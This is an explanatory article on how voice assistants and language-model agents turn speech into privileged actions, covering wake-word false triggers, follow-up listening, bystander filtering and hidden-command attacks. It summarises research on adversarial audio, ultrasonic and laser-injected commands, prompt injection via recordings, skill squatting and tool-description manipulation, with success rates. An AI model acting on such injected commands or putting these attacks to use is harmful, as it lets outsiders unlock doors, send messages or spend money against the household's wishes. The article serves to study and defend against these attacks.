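# Fuzzy Intent Matching and Privileged Actions in Voice Assistants and AI Agents

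## How a spoken request becomes an action

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests. Familiar examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini for Home, which between them run on phones, watches and household speakers. Many requests are trivial, such as playing a song or setting a kitchen timer. Others involve privileged actions, such as unlocking a door, sending a message or making a payment. An action is privileged if it is costly, hard to undo or reserved for certain people. When Amazon announced new speakers in October 2026, it said the newest version of Alexa had hundreds of millions of customers (Amazon, 2026). One of those speakers, the $99.99 Echo Dot, connects to compatible door locks out of the box.

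All these assistants use fuzzy matching, which means they accept the closest or most probable interpretation of an input instead of requiring an exact match. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs actions on someone's behalf, do the same. Speech varies too much to be matched exactly, as a password is, and a system flexible enough to understand most people will sometimes detect a request that nobody made. An unsafe activation occurs when such a mistake leads to a privileged action that no authorised person asked for.

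### From the microphone to the lock

The microphone in a smart speaker is always on. A small detector on the device listens for the wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that makes the device start treating speech as a request. The detector described in Apple's *Hey Siri* scores how closely the most recent sound matches the phrase and compares the score with a threshold. A server with far more computing power then checks the first words again.

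Once the device is awake, a speech recogniser turns the sound into a written transcript, and software matches the transcript to an intent and its slots. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* defines an intent as an action that fulfils a spoken request, and slots as the intent's arguments. In "unlock the back door", unlocking is the intent and the back door fills the slot. Many intents belong to skills, which are third-party programs that a voice assistant starts when a request matches them. Developers supply sample phrases for their skills' intents, and Amazon's *Design the Custom Intents for Your Skill* says that a good range of samples lets a skill handle requests that don't match any of them word for word. If a user says "order some food" and leaves a slot empty, the skill can ask what food and look for the missing value in whatever comes next.

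Google Cloud's *Intent matching* describes how Dialogflow, Google's tool for building conversational systems, chooses an intent. Dialogflow scores candidate intents from 0.0 (completely uncertain) to 1.0 (completely certain) and selects the highest-scoring one if it reaches the threshold. If none does, it uses a default intent and typically replies that it did not understand.

The last steps are a permission check, if the system has one, and execution. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) examined products built on Alexa, Siri, Facebook's Portal and Google Assistant, and found that this check was often missing. With some important exceptions, a system told to open the garage door opened it, so a successful match also served as permission.

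### When a language model chooses the action

In the older design, developers had to anticipate the phrases people would use, and users had to remember formulas such as "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]". *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post by Amazon's chief technology officer on All Things Distributed, describes the replacement, in which developers expose what their service can do and a large language model works out which function a customer wants. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function with specific arguments. Alexa+ can turn a casual remark about rustic white picture frames, "around 11 by 17", into a product search, refine it over several turns and complete the purchase.

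Voice assistants now perform more kinds of privileged actions and accept more varied phrasings. Alexa+ can buy concert tickets with a payment method already on file, according to Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025), and it can chain actions, such as booking a restaurant table and then texting a friend about it. According to Google's release notes (2026), Gemini for Home users can say "lower it a tad", or start a timer, the vacuum cleaner and some music in one request.

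Amazon acknowledges that language models are unpredictable and often answer the same question differently. It considers this unacceptable for controlling devices in a home, so it added techniques to ground the model's answers. Language models also lack a built-in equivalent of Dialogflow's explicit fallback, which prevents any action from running when the confidence score is below a threshold. An unsure language model may ask a question or produce a plausible tool call, and no threshold determines which unless a developer adds one.

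Some agents also work without a transcript. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of agents that act on sound, separates systems that first convert speech to text from those that feed the model a numerical representation of the audio, either continuous or cut into discrete units. Models of the second kind, called audio language models, can pick up tone of voice and background events that a transcript would lose. But safeguards that rely on reading a transcript can't check these requests, because no transcript is produced.

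### Near misses and the threshold

A word sounds different each time someone says it, and accent, distance, echo and background noise also change what the microphone picks up, so a wake-word detector that required an exact match would reject nearly everyone. Apple says the difficulties for its own system include background noise, phrases that resemble the trigger, and making a trigger as short as "Siri" work across many locales. After the wake word, the assistant also has to handle different phrasings of the same request. Someone who wants a forecast may ask "what's the weather" or, less likely, request the "present weather condition", and Amazon recommends that developers provide for both.

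The assistant must also determine whether a person is talking to it. "Turn that on" sounds the same whether someone says it to a spouse or to a smart speaker. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) argue that the system cannot tell from such a phrase alone and needs the preceding seconds of interaction.

Each of these judgements compares a score with a threshold, and the system can wrongly let an input through (a false accept) or wrongly refuse one (a false reject). Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, and lowering it does the reverse. Oracle's *Tune Intent Resolution Before Publishing* warns developers that a higher threshold makes the remaining matches more certain but leaves more genuine requests below it.

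Kim and colleagues at the company Attention Labs tested a system that decides whether speech is meant for the device. They used 60 hours of English recordings with several speakers and a threshold of 0.70. With sound alone, 89% of the speech the system passed on was addressed to the device, and it caught 83% of all speech addressed to the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 97% and 93% at the same threshold, because it gave the system better evidence, which can improve both figures at once in a way that adjusting the threshold cannot. These are a vendor's results on its own data, which it deliberately stocked with ambiguous exchanges, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in an ordinary kitchen.

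Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a score p is an honest probability that a request is genuine. Accepting it risks a loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a false accept, and refusing it risks p times the cost of a false reject. Accepting is therefore worthwhile only when

p > cost of false accept ÷ (cost of false accept + cost of false reject).

If wrongly accepting a request is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the confidence threshold should be 0.5, but if opening the front door to a stranger is 99 times as bad as making the owner repeat a sentence, it should be 0.99. A wake-word detector has to apply its threshold before the system has determined whether the speaker wants to play a song or unlock the front door. A threshold that suits songs is far too low for locks, so any stricter check for locks has to come after the wake-word stage.

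### The Portland recording

In May 2018, a man in Seattle phoned his employer's family in Portland, Oregon, and told them to unplug all their Amazon devices. He had received a recording of the couple talking at home about hardwood floors. The family had devices in every room, controlling the heat, the lights and the security system. The local television station KIRO 7 broke the story.

Amazon's explanation, printed in full in Fortune's *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018), describes four matches in a row. The Echo woke because of "a word in background conversation sounding like 'Alexa'". It interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. It then asked aloud who should receive the message and matched more of the conversation to a name in the customer's contact list. Finally, it read the name back with a questioning "right?"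 and interpreted something in the conversation as "right". Amazon called the sequence unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely.

The woman at the centre of the case, who gave only her first name, Danielle, remembered it differently. She told KIRO 7 that the device gave no audible warning before sending anything, and that an Amazon engineer had told her it "just guessed" what they were saying. The two accounts could both be true if the device played its question softly while nobody in the room was paying attention, although neither she nor Amazon offered that explanation.

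By Amazon's account, the Echo asked for a recipient and for confirmation, so both steps that might have stopped the message ran without a breakdown. The basic weakness of spoken approval is that the device can take its answers from the same conversation that set off the mistake, as the Echo did here.

### Who spoke, and to whom

Wang and colleagues offer a compact way to state what went wrong. A system receives a sound x in a context c. A function G infers the source of the sound, s, and its intended addressee, d. A policy P then decides whether the requested operation u may go ahead, with 1 for "allow" and 0 for "deny":

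(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c),  â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c),  a∗ = P(s∗, d∗, u, c)

A hat marks a value the system inferred, and a star marks the true value. Security fails when â = 1 and a∗ = 0, meaning that the policy allowed an operation it would have denied based on who was actually speaking and to whom.

In the Portland case, the source was legitimate because the speakers were allowed to send messages from that device. The error was in d, since they were talking to each other. Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person, would not have detected the error.

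The formula assumes that the system has identified the operation correctly, because the same u appears in both decisions. If the owner says "lock" and the recogniser writes "unlock", the source and addressee are correct, both decisions come out as "allow", and the door unlocks. The formula also does not test whether the policy is sound. Under a rule that lets any voice in earshot unlock the door, a burglar's command counts as permitted. The definition of an unsafe activation covers both cases, provided that "authorised" means what the household would want and not just what the settings allow.

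### Multiplying the stages

Amazon's word "unlikely" rests on an intuition about multiplication: four improbable matches in a row must be very improbable indeed. Consider only sound that contains no authorised request for the action, and let r be the number of such stretches of sound that reach the microphone each day. Let W stand for waking up, I for matching a privileged intent, S for filling its slots and A for passing whatever approval step exists. Then

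unsafe activations per day = r × P(W) × P(I | W) × P(S | W, I) × P(A | W, I, S).

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the stages are independent. A manufacturer that tests each stage separately on random household speech measures P(W), P(I), P(S) and P(A) without the conditions, and the product of those four can be far smaller than the true joint probability.

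Treating the stages as independent can greatly understate the risk of an unsafe activation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a device hears 1,000 stray sounds a day and each of its four stages, tested alone, passes one in 100. If the stages were independent, an unsafe activation would occur about once every 270 years. But if each of the three later stages passes one in five once the device has woken, an unsafe activation would occur about every twelve and a half days.

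The second pattern is likely because every stage processes the same sound. Audio that has falsely triggered one detector resembles the wake word and is probably loud and clear enough to yield a confident transcript, which limits how much a second check can help. *Voice trigger detection from LVCSR hypothesis lattices* (2020) describes how Apple can recheck a wake-up using the output of the large server recogniser, which runs on every utterance anyway. The larger model will correct many of the smaller one's errors, but if a television character actually says the phrase, both models will detect it.

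Each follow-up question makes it easier for the device to mistake stray speech for an answer. People who were talking when the device woke will probably still be talking when it asks its question, and by then it is listening for a narrower set of replies. Dialogflow, for example, favours intents that fit the active context. After "To whom?" the natural candidates are the names in a contact list, and after "right?" there are roughly two, yes and no.

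Newer designs can link these stages more closely. Wang and colleagues cite SELMA, a single speech-enabled language model that detects the wake word, judges whether speech is meant for the device, and transcribes it. One weakness in such a model could affect all three tasks. Other designs drop the wake word for follow-up requests. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) proposed letting an Amazon device listen again after a first request without a second wake word, relying on a classifier to screen out background speech. Google now offers follow-up listening as Continued Conversation. While it is active, P(W) is in effect 1, and the classifier has to screen out speech that the wake word requirement would otherwise have excluded. In June 2026, Google was still announcing improvements in how well Gemini ignores background speech in that mode, along with fewer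 accidental wake-ups, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (2026).

### Accidents, attackers and developers

In the Portland incident, nobody wanted the message sent, and the sound was whatever the household happened to make. The product of r and the probabilities is the right tool for analyzing such accidents, because engineers can measure and reduce these values.

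Malicious third parties can choose a sound to pass every stage, and if it fails they can often try again. They may be nearby, such as a visitor or someone calling through a window. Designers long relied on walls and locked doors to keep attackers out, and treated anyone close enough to be heard as legitimate. Sugawara and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong by triggering microphones with laser light from up to 110 metres away, through closed glass. Other remote routes include a phone app that plays commands aloud, or a recording that someone asks an agent to summarise. The recording is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in material it was only meant to read or hear.

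A malicious developer can divert spoken requests without playing any audio, by publishing a skill whose name the speech recogniser regularly confuses with another's. Researchers call this skill squatting. Agents built on language models are open to a similar attack, in which an attacker alters a tool's description so that the model is more likely to choose it. Wang and colleagues note that most tests of this attack have used text agents and that speech has received little attention. In both attacks, the rightful owner makes a legitimate request to the right device, so checks on who is speaking and whether they are addressing the device will pass even though the request goes to the wrong program.

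## Wake words and accidental activation

The Portland accident began when an Echo accepted another word as "Alexa". How often that happens depends on the detector, its threshold and what people say near it. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) studied all three. They gained full access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo, then played nearly two weeks of television, news and recorded speech to 11 smart speakers and logged what activated them.

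### Two detectors and a list of advertisements

An Echo's detector has to be small because it runs all day on cheap hardware. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and detection used about half the time of a 1 GHz processor. The detector gives sounds a confidence score from 0.0 to 1.0 for containing the wake word. In software from October 2019, the Echo accepted scores above 0.57. It treated scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses, leaving its light off and sending no audio to Amazon. While the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the extra sound makes a real "Alexa" harder to detect. A stray word scoring 0.5 would therefore wake the device while it was playing music, but not while it was silent.

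When the Echo accepts a score, its light turns on and it starts streaming audio to Amazon, beginning about half a second before the suspected wake word. A larger speech recogniser in Amazon's cloud then checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, it signals the Echo to stop, and the light goes out within a second or two. By then the Echo has uploaded at least one or two seconds of household sound. If the recogniser does find the wake word, the upload can last ten seconds or more, and the assistant treats whatever follows as a request. Amazon added this check in 2017, and its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which also cover Alexa+, still describe it. Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also used cloud checks. Enrolling a voice profile made no difference at this stage, since a smart speaker wakes for anyone.

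Neither check helps when a television advertisement actually contains the word "Alexa". To catch these advertisements, the Echo compares incoming sound with audio fingerprints, which are compact signatures that identify particular recordings. The Echo in the study stored 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly for Amazon's current advertisements, while Amazon's servers held a larger set. When someone says the wake word on live television, Amazon receives identical audio from many homes at once and tells the devices to stop. These methods cover recordings that Amazon has already fingerprinted or that many households play at the same time, but not other recordings, such as a podcast playing in one home. The Echo also reported matches for some commercials whose fingerprints it had not stored.

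### What woke the speakers

For the main experiment, the researchers put the speakers in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker and attached a light sensor to each status light. They prepared 13 samples of 24 hours each: five television shows, four newscasts and four collections of speech used to develop speech recognisers. They played every sample twice, because the same recording can produce different results, and then replayed each suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers discarded any case in which someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

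Seven of the 11 speakers used English wake words. The main totals cover 12 of the samples and leave out a set of dinner-party recordings, which contain less speech.

These counts also set rough limits on a daily rate. "Alexa" had 99 accidental triggers in 12 days of audio, which is 8.3 a day if every trigger fired both times the audio was played, and half that if each fired only once.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 12 samples | Extra triggers in the dinner-party sample | Triggers per 24 hours of audio (12 samples) |
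|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 197 | 1 | 8.2–16.4 |
| Alexa | 99 | 1 | 4.1–8.3 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 | 3.2–6.4 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 | 2.4–4.8 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 | 1.8–3.6 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 7 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 | 0.3–0.7 |

The figures in the last column are for a device one metre from speech that continues all day. In a household with four hours of comparable sound a day, an Echo with the wake word "Alexa" would wake by mistake about five to ten times a week.

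Only 8 of Cortana's 197 triggers, the most in the table, also got past Microsoft's cloud check. For the other wake words, the cloud recogniser typically accepted about half of the local detector's mistakes, although the share varied. If that holds for "Alexa", around 50 of its triggers would have led the assistant to process a request, many more than for Cortana. These figures are approximate because the researchers inferred them mainly from how long each device's light stayed on. Still, a second recogniser that accepts half of the first one's mistakes adds much less protection than an independent check would.

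Most of the mistakes were also repeatable. On the Amazon and Google speakers, around three quarters of the triggers fired in at least four of the ten replays. Triggers on the Apple and Microsoft speakers were less consistent.

Researchers at Northeastern University got a different ranking when they played 125 hours of Netflix shows. Tech Brew (2020) reported that Apple's HomePod and Cortana devices woke by accident most often. According to TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*, speakers woke up to 19 times a day, with the HomePod the worst and the Echo Dot the best. Apple may have changed its detector between the two tests. The replays could also have removed some of the HomePod's less repeatable mistakes from the other study. Consumer Reports described an earlier Northeastern trial in which four Echos produced 63 false positives in 21 hours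 of audiobooks, or about 18 per speaker per day. The daily rates in the table are therefore accurate to within a factor of a few at best, and all of them describe software from around 2020.

A detector must be very accurate to make only eight mistakes a day. Suppose, as a simplification, that it makes one judgement per second, or 86,400 a day. Eight errors would then mean it is right more than 99.99% of the time. Nearly all of those judgements concern sound that is not a request, so even a tiny false accept rate can produce several false wakes a day. If the household makes 20 genuine requests a day, eight false wakes would be 29% of all activations.

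The same multiplication applies across homes. With invented but modest figures, 100 million households with one false wake each per week would have about 14 million a day in total. If one in a million of those led to a privileged action, there would be about 14 unsafe activations a day.

### Why "commuter" wakes "Computer"

Many of the false triggers that Schönherr and colleagues reported sound like the wake words. "A lesson" was detected as "Alexa", "commuter" as "Computer", "OK, cool" as "OK Google" and "a city" as "Hey Siri". Names also caused false activations, such as "Montana" for "Cortana". Six hours of noise without speech or music activated no assistants, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* was detected as "Alexa".

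To predict such confusions, the researchers used an edit distance, which measures the changes needed to turn one word into another. They applied it to phones, the individual sounds of speech, instead of letters:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) ÷ N

The distance between a wake word and another word is (sS + dD + iI)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of phones substituted, deleted and inserted, s, d and i are the weights for each kind of change, and N is the number of phones in the wake word. "Computer" has eight phones, and "commuter" lacks only the "p", so the distance between them is 1/8 when every weight is 1.

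Weighting all phone changes equally is unrealistic, because swapping one vowel for another changes a word's sound less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. The researchers therefore estimated a separate weight for each phone by altering transcripts of synthesised words and measuring how a trained recogniser's score changed. Because the weights reflect these score changes, the distance also predicts confusions. A word at a small distance from the wake word loses only a little of the detector's score, so it may stay above the threshold. Extra phones lowered the score much less than missing ones, which makes sense if a detector can find its pattern inside a longer phrase.

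The researchers played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and ranked them by distance from the wake word, using overall weights they had fitted on other wake words. Of the 100 words closest to "Alexa", 24 woke the Echo, compared with 9 when all changes had equal weight. For "Computer", 32 did, compared with 17. The phone weights made the predictions slightly worse for Cortana. The test also used only 255 of the 826 observed triggers, because no choice of weights put the others near their wake word. Similar sound therefore explains many accidental activations, but most of the triggers in this experiment had some other cause.

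Distance is still useful when choosing a wake word. "Echo" is short, yet fewer words triggered it than "Hey Cortana", which suggests that distance from everyday speech matters as well as length. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) proposes averaging a wake word's likely confusions over a whole vocabulary. It gives "Anne" as an example of a poor choice because people often say "and". A wake word that works well in English may not work well in another language. German speakers often say "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which some Echos mistook for "Amazon". Similar-sounding skill names cause the same kind of confusion after the wake word.

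### Is anyone talking to the device?

A detector that never mistook one word for another would still wake at the wrong times. In the four days of news audio, Schönherr and colleagues logged 62 cases in which the broadcast contained the word "Amazon", 49 about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest. The table of accidental triggers leaves these cases out, although nobody was talking to an Echo.

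Device-directed speech detection judges whether a person is speaking to the assistant at all. It can use the words, the tone of voice and what happened just before. *SELMA* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) explains that assistants use it both to catch false wakes and to accept follow-up requests that have no wake word.

In Apple's results, detection gets harder as the spoken cue gets shorter. Researchers often measure a detector by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) trained a model small enough to run on a device. Its equal error rate was 1.05% for the two-word phrase "Hey Agent", 4.19% for "Agent" alone, and 8.70% for follow-up requests with no wake word. The much larger SELMA model had an equal error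 rate of 0.12% when detecting the trigger phrase, but 7.78% when judging whether speech was meant for the assistant.

An error rate near 8% means that, at that threshold, an assistant would treat about one in 12 remarks to someone else as a request. Companies test on private recordings of differing difficulty, so it is hard to tell whether the technology is improving. Kim and colleagues cite an equal error rate of 5.2% for Amazon's 2018 classifier, lower than either of Apple's newer figures.

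SELMA is built on Qwen-Audio-Chat, a general audio language model. Before it was trained to detect device-directed speech, Qwen-Audio-Chat had an error rate of 51.7% on the task, about the same as guessing (50%).

Context from earlier interactions helps a great deal. When Kim and colleagues removed the recent interaction history from their audio-and-video system, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Their test set was deliberately ambiguous, so the drop might be smaller elsewhere. They also cite work by Rudovic and colleagues, who cut false alarms in follow-up conversation by 20–40% by taking the user's previous query into account.

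Sowański and Leszczyński (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, generated 62.3 hours of dialogue to train a system that judges follow-ups after one initial wake word. It performed well on synthetic scenes, which are probably less messy than real conversations at home.

### Follow-up listening in current products

MacRumors (2018) reported that when Amazon introduced Follow-Up Mode that year, the Echo listened for five seconds after a response. Amazon now turns the mode on for compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+, and leaves it on if the customer later goes back to the older version. In its FAQs, Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake other speech for a follow-up, for example when someone asks it a question and then talks to another person in the room. The light still shows when the device is listening, but people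 have to notice it.

In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) examined 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which human annotators had labelled 1,309 unintentional. They used a language model to review each activation after transcription and block it if the model's confidence that it was unintentional passed a threshold. They then added a memory of past errors, which the system builds from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating an ignored request.

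| Confidence required to block | Unintended activations let through, without → with memory | Genuine requests blocked, without → with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44.7% → 56.8% | 21.0% → 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 74.6% → 59.3% | 10.9% → 6.5% |
| 0.95 | 97.2% → 82.1% | 0.2% → 2.8% |

At 0.90, the memory reduced both kinds of error, but well over half of the unintended activations still got through. These are hard cases, because each had already woken the assistant, and the genuine requests in the table all involved noise, background speech or some other difficulty. The results somewhat overstate performance, since they include interactions from which the system had learned its patterns. A more basic problem for privileged actions is that the system learns from the user's reaction to a mistake, so the mistake has to happen first. That may be acceptable when the assistant plays an unwanted song, but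 it is too late to say "stop" after the assistant has sent a message.

Replacing the spoken wake word with a button doesn't prevent unintended input either. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. It listens when the wearer touches the screen or after it has started a conversation itself. Over six months in 2024–2025, they collected inputs that Dialogflow had scored too low to match any intent. Of 3,030 distinct examples, 71% were unintended, often fragments of background conversation or television.

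Such fallbacks made up 6–7% of all requests, so unintended input that the threshold caught made up roughly 4–5%. The dataset doesn't include stray speech that happened to match an intent, so the full share of unintended input may be higher.

The researchers also tested whether software could separate the unintended inputs from the genuine ones using only the transcripts. The reported precision and recall imply that one simple classifier accepted about 9% of the unintended inputs and rejected 10% of the genuine ones. A small Qwen 3.5 language model, given a few examples, accepted nearly four fifths of the unintended inputs. A small Gemma 4 model accepted only about 8% of them, but it rejected 17% of the genuine ones. How well an assistant can filter out stray speech with a language model therefore depends heavily on which model its developer picks.

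### Picking out one voice

An audio language model receives everyone's speech in the same recording, so it also has to work out whose speech it should use. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called SH-Bench. Each of its 200 test recordings contains a main speaker and a bystander, with five multiple-choice questions about what each of them said. One option is always a version of "I don't know".

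In general mode, the model should answer every question. In selective mode, it receives a description of the main speaker and an instruction to listen only to that person, so "I don't know" becomes the right answer to any question about the bystander. The overall score, selective efficacy, is the harmonic mean of four accuracies, one for each speaker in each mode:

SE = 4 ÷ (1/A₁ + 1/A₂ + 1/A₃ + 1/A₄)

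One low accuracy pulls selective efficacy down, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Llama-Omni2, for example, declined 87% of the bystander questions in selective mode but answered only 33% of the main speaker's questions correctly. The ordinary average of its four accuracies is 58%, while its selective efficacy is 34%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models without special training, at 75.8%. In selective mode, it correctly answered 97% of the questions about the main speaker but declined only 59% of those about the bystander. Without the description of the main speaker, the share it declined fell to 46%. Understanding more speech did not make a model better at ignoring it. Among the models without special training, Kimi-Audio was the best at answering bystander questions in general mode (67%) and the worst at declining them in selective mode (31%).

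SH-Bench tests answers to questions, not tool calls, and its models date from 2025. Even so, a model that uses a bystander's words after being explicitly told to ignore them would probably also have trouble ignoring a bystander's request to open the door.

After Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 3,768 artificial mixtures of speech, Step-Audio-2-mini declined 96% of questions about the bystander, up from 32%, with no loss of accuracy on the main speaker. Qwen-2.5-Omni declined 94%, up from 48%. But when the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, the fine-tuned Qwen model still chose the correct answer about the bystander 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The bystander's words could therefore still influence what the model did, even though it had learned to decline questions about them.

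## Commands that machines hear and people do not

The false wakes in the previous section came from ordinary speech, which people in a living room would also have heard, so they could have told the smart speaker to stop. An attacker would prefer a command that the household can't hear, or hears without recognising it as a command. Researchers have demonstrated such commands since the mid-2010s. Many work only under laboratory conditions, but one travelled 75 metres from a bell tower into an office.

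### What recognisers and microphones pick up

Some hidden commands exploit differences between speech recognisers and human hearing. A typical recogniser cuts a recording into windows of about 20 milliseconds, reduces each window to a short list of numbers called features, and discards the rest. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) point out that many different sounds produce nearly the same features. People rely on some of the discarded information, so a sound can seem like noise to them but still produce the features of "turn on airplane mode".

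The other gap is between what microphones are built to detect and what they actually respond to. Ideally, a microphone's electrical output is proportional to the sound that reaches it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe a real microphone as

output = A × input + B × input²

where A and B depend on the hardware. The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the original sound, and some of them can fall within the range of speech even when the original was ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Phones do filter out ultrasound, but the filter comes after the microphone, and by then the new signal looks like ordinary speech.

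Microphones also respond to light. Sugawara and colleagues opened one up and found two causes. Light on the microphone's chip produced a current that the chip treated as sound, and covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this. The diaphragm, a thin membrane that normally moves with sound, still responded, probably because the light made it vibrate, an effect Alexander Graham Bell discovered in 1880.

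The two gaps need different fixes. A company can replace a recogniser with a software update, but a microphone that responds to light or ultrasound will keep doing so until someone shields or replaces it.

### Noise that a recogniser transcribes

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain from the difference between recognisers and human hearing. In their first experiments, the attacker didn't know how the recogniser worked internally and could only observe its transcriptions. The researchers played distorted commands to two smartphones about three metres away in a conference room, with background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. They also paid online workers to transcribe the commands.

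| Command | Phones recognised it, normal → distorted | People understood it, normal → distorted |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% → 95% | 89% → 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% → 45% | 69% → 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% → 40% | 87% → 94% |

The distorted "OK Google" worked as intended. The distorted "Call 911" failed, because people understood it slightly better than the clear version. The researchers had judged the distorted version unintelligible before the test, and suggested that Americans may have recognized it because they know the phrase so well.

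These commands were loud, at about 88 decibels next to the phones. Recognition failed when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 decibels above the background noise. Anyone at home would therefore have heard something, even if they didn't know what it was.

In the second set, the attacker knew everything about the target, an open-source recogniser called CMU Sphinx. Only one of 377 human transcriptions captured the meaning of a hidden command, compared with 74% for normal speech. When the researchers placed a hidden command between two spoken sentences, only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it. Sphinx recognised one hidden command in 82 of 100 attempts. But the microphone was half a metre from the loudspeaker in a quiet room, and preparing the command for that equipment took 32 hours.

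An attacker can also hide a command inside a harmless recording. An audio adversarial example is a recording altered slightly so that a speech recogniser transcribes something different from what people hear. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a targeted version, in which the attacker chooses the transcript. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as an attack that needs full knowledge of the recogniser, here the open-source DeepSpeech, and works on digital files but not through the air. A recording played aloud loses energy on the way to the microphone and picks up echoes from walls and furniture, and these effects often ruin small changes to the waveform.

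Later researchers tried to remove these limits. Abdullah and colleagues reported successful attacks on all 12 speech and speaker recognition models they tested, including seven proprietary ones, without using any knowledge of the models' internals. But they assumed that the target device was only a foot from the loudspeaker. Devil's Whisper hid commands in music. SMACK changed the rhythm and intonation of speech without adding noise.

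### The same attacks on newer products

Wang, Yan and colleagues repeated many of these attacks on commercial products from 2023. They uploaded sound files directly to speech-to-text services, then played the sounds aloud to voice assistants. The table shows successes out of ten.

| Attack | Uploaded to Google / Amazon / Microsoft | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
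| Hidden Voice Commands | 9 / 9 / 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Abdullah and colleagues, best variant | 9 / 8 / 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 / 2 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8 / 0 / 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the uploaded files still fooled at least one service, but few attacks worked over the air, even though the loudspeaker in the first two rows was only half a metre from the microphone. None of the hidden wake words from the 2016 attack worked at all. The longer commands did better, probably because the recognisers could guess missing words from context. They may also have been less hidden than their name suggests, since a standard measure of intelligibility indicated that people could make out some of the words.

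The protection seems to come from the sound travelling through the air and from processing on the device. Wang, Yan and colleagues suspect that the assistants remove the hidden changes before recognition, and that they reject noisy commands to avoid waking by accident. Rejecting noisy commands can also block genuine ones. Siri and Bixby, which resisted the noise-like attacks best, were also the most likely to miss a genuine wake word in a noisy room. When the wake word was only 5 decibels louder than the background noise, Siri woke 20% of the time and Bixby never, compared with 70% for Google's assistant.

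None of this helps an agent that receives audio as a file, for example when someone asks it to summarise a recording. The upload results apply in that case, and they were much worse.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. An attack that fails all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers who can try repeatedly don't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%.

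SMACK did best through the air, but it can only produce transcripts that sound similar to the original speech. In one example, "typhoon is coming" became "an iPhone is coming", which Bixby corrected because it made no sense. People can hear SMACK's recordings clearly but don't notice that the assistant transcribes them as something else.

### Ultrasound through air and tables

Microphone attacks use signals that people can't hear, so attackers don't have to disguise them. Zhang and colleagues tested ultrasonic commands on 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They counted an attempt as successful only if the recogniser got every word right.

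An Amazon Echo accepted "open the back door" from 165 centimetres away. An iPhone 4s accepted a command from 175 centimetres, the longest distance in the study, but an iPhone 6s had to be within 4 centimetres. An iPhone 6 Plus woke at 2 centimetres but never recognised the command that followed. All three phones ran Siri, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits affected the results more than the recogniser did. Two iPhone SEs with the same specifications gave similar results.

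The researchers worked in a laboratory with moderate background noise, pointed each device's microphone straight at the ultrasonic speaker, and used whichever microphone responded best. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal, reports somewhat better results, with 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres.

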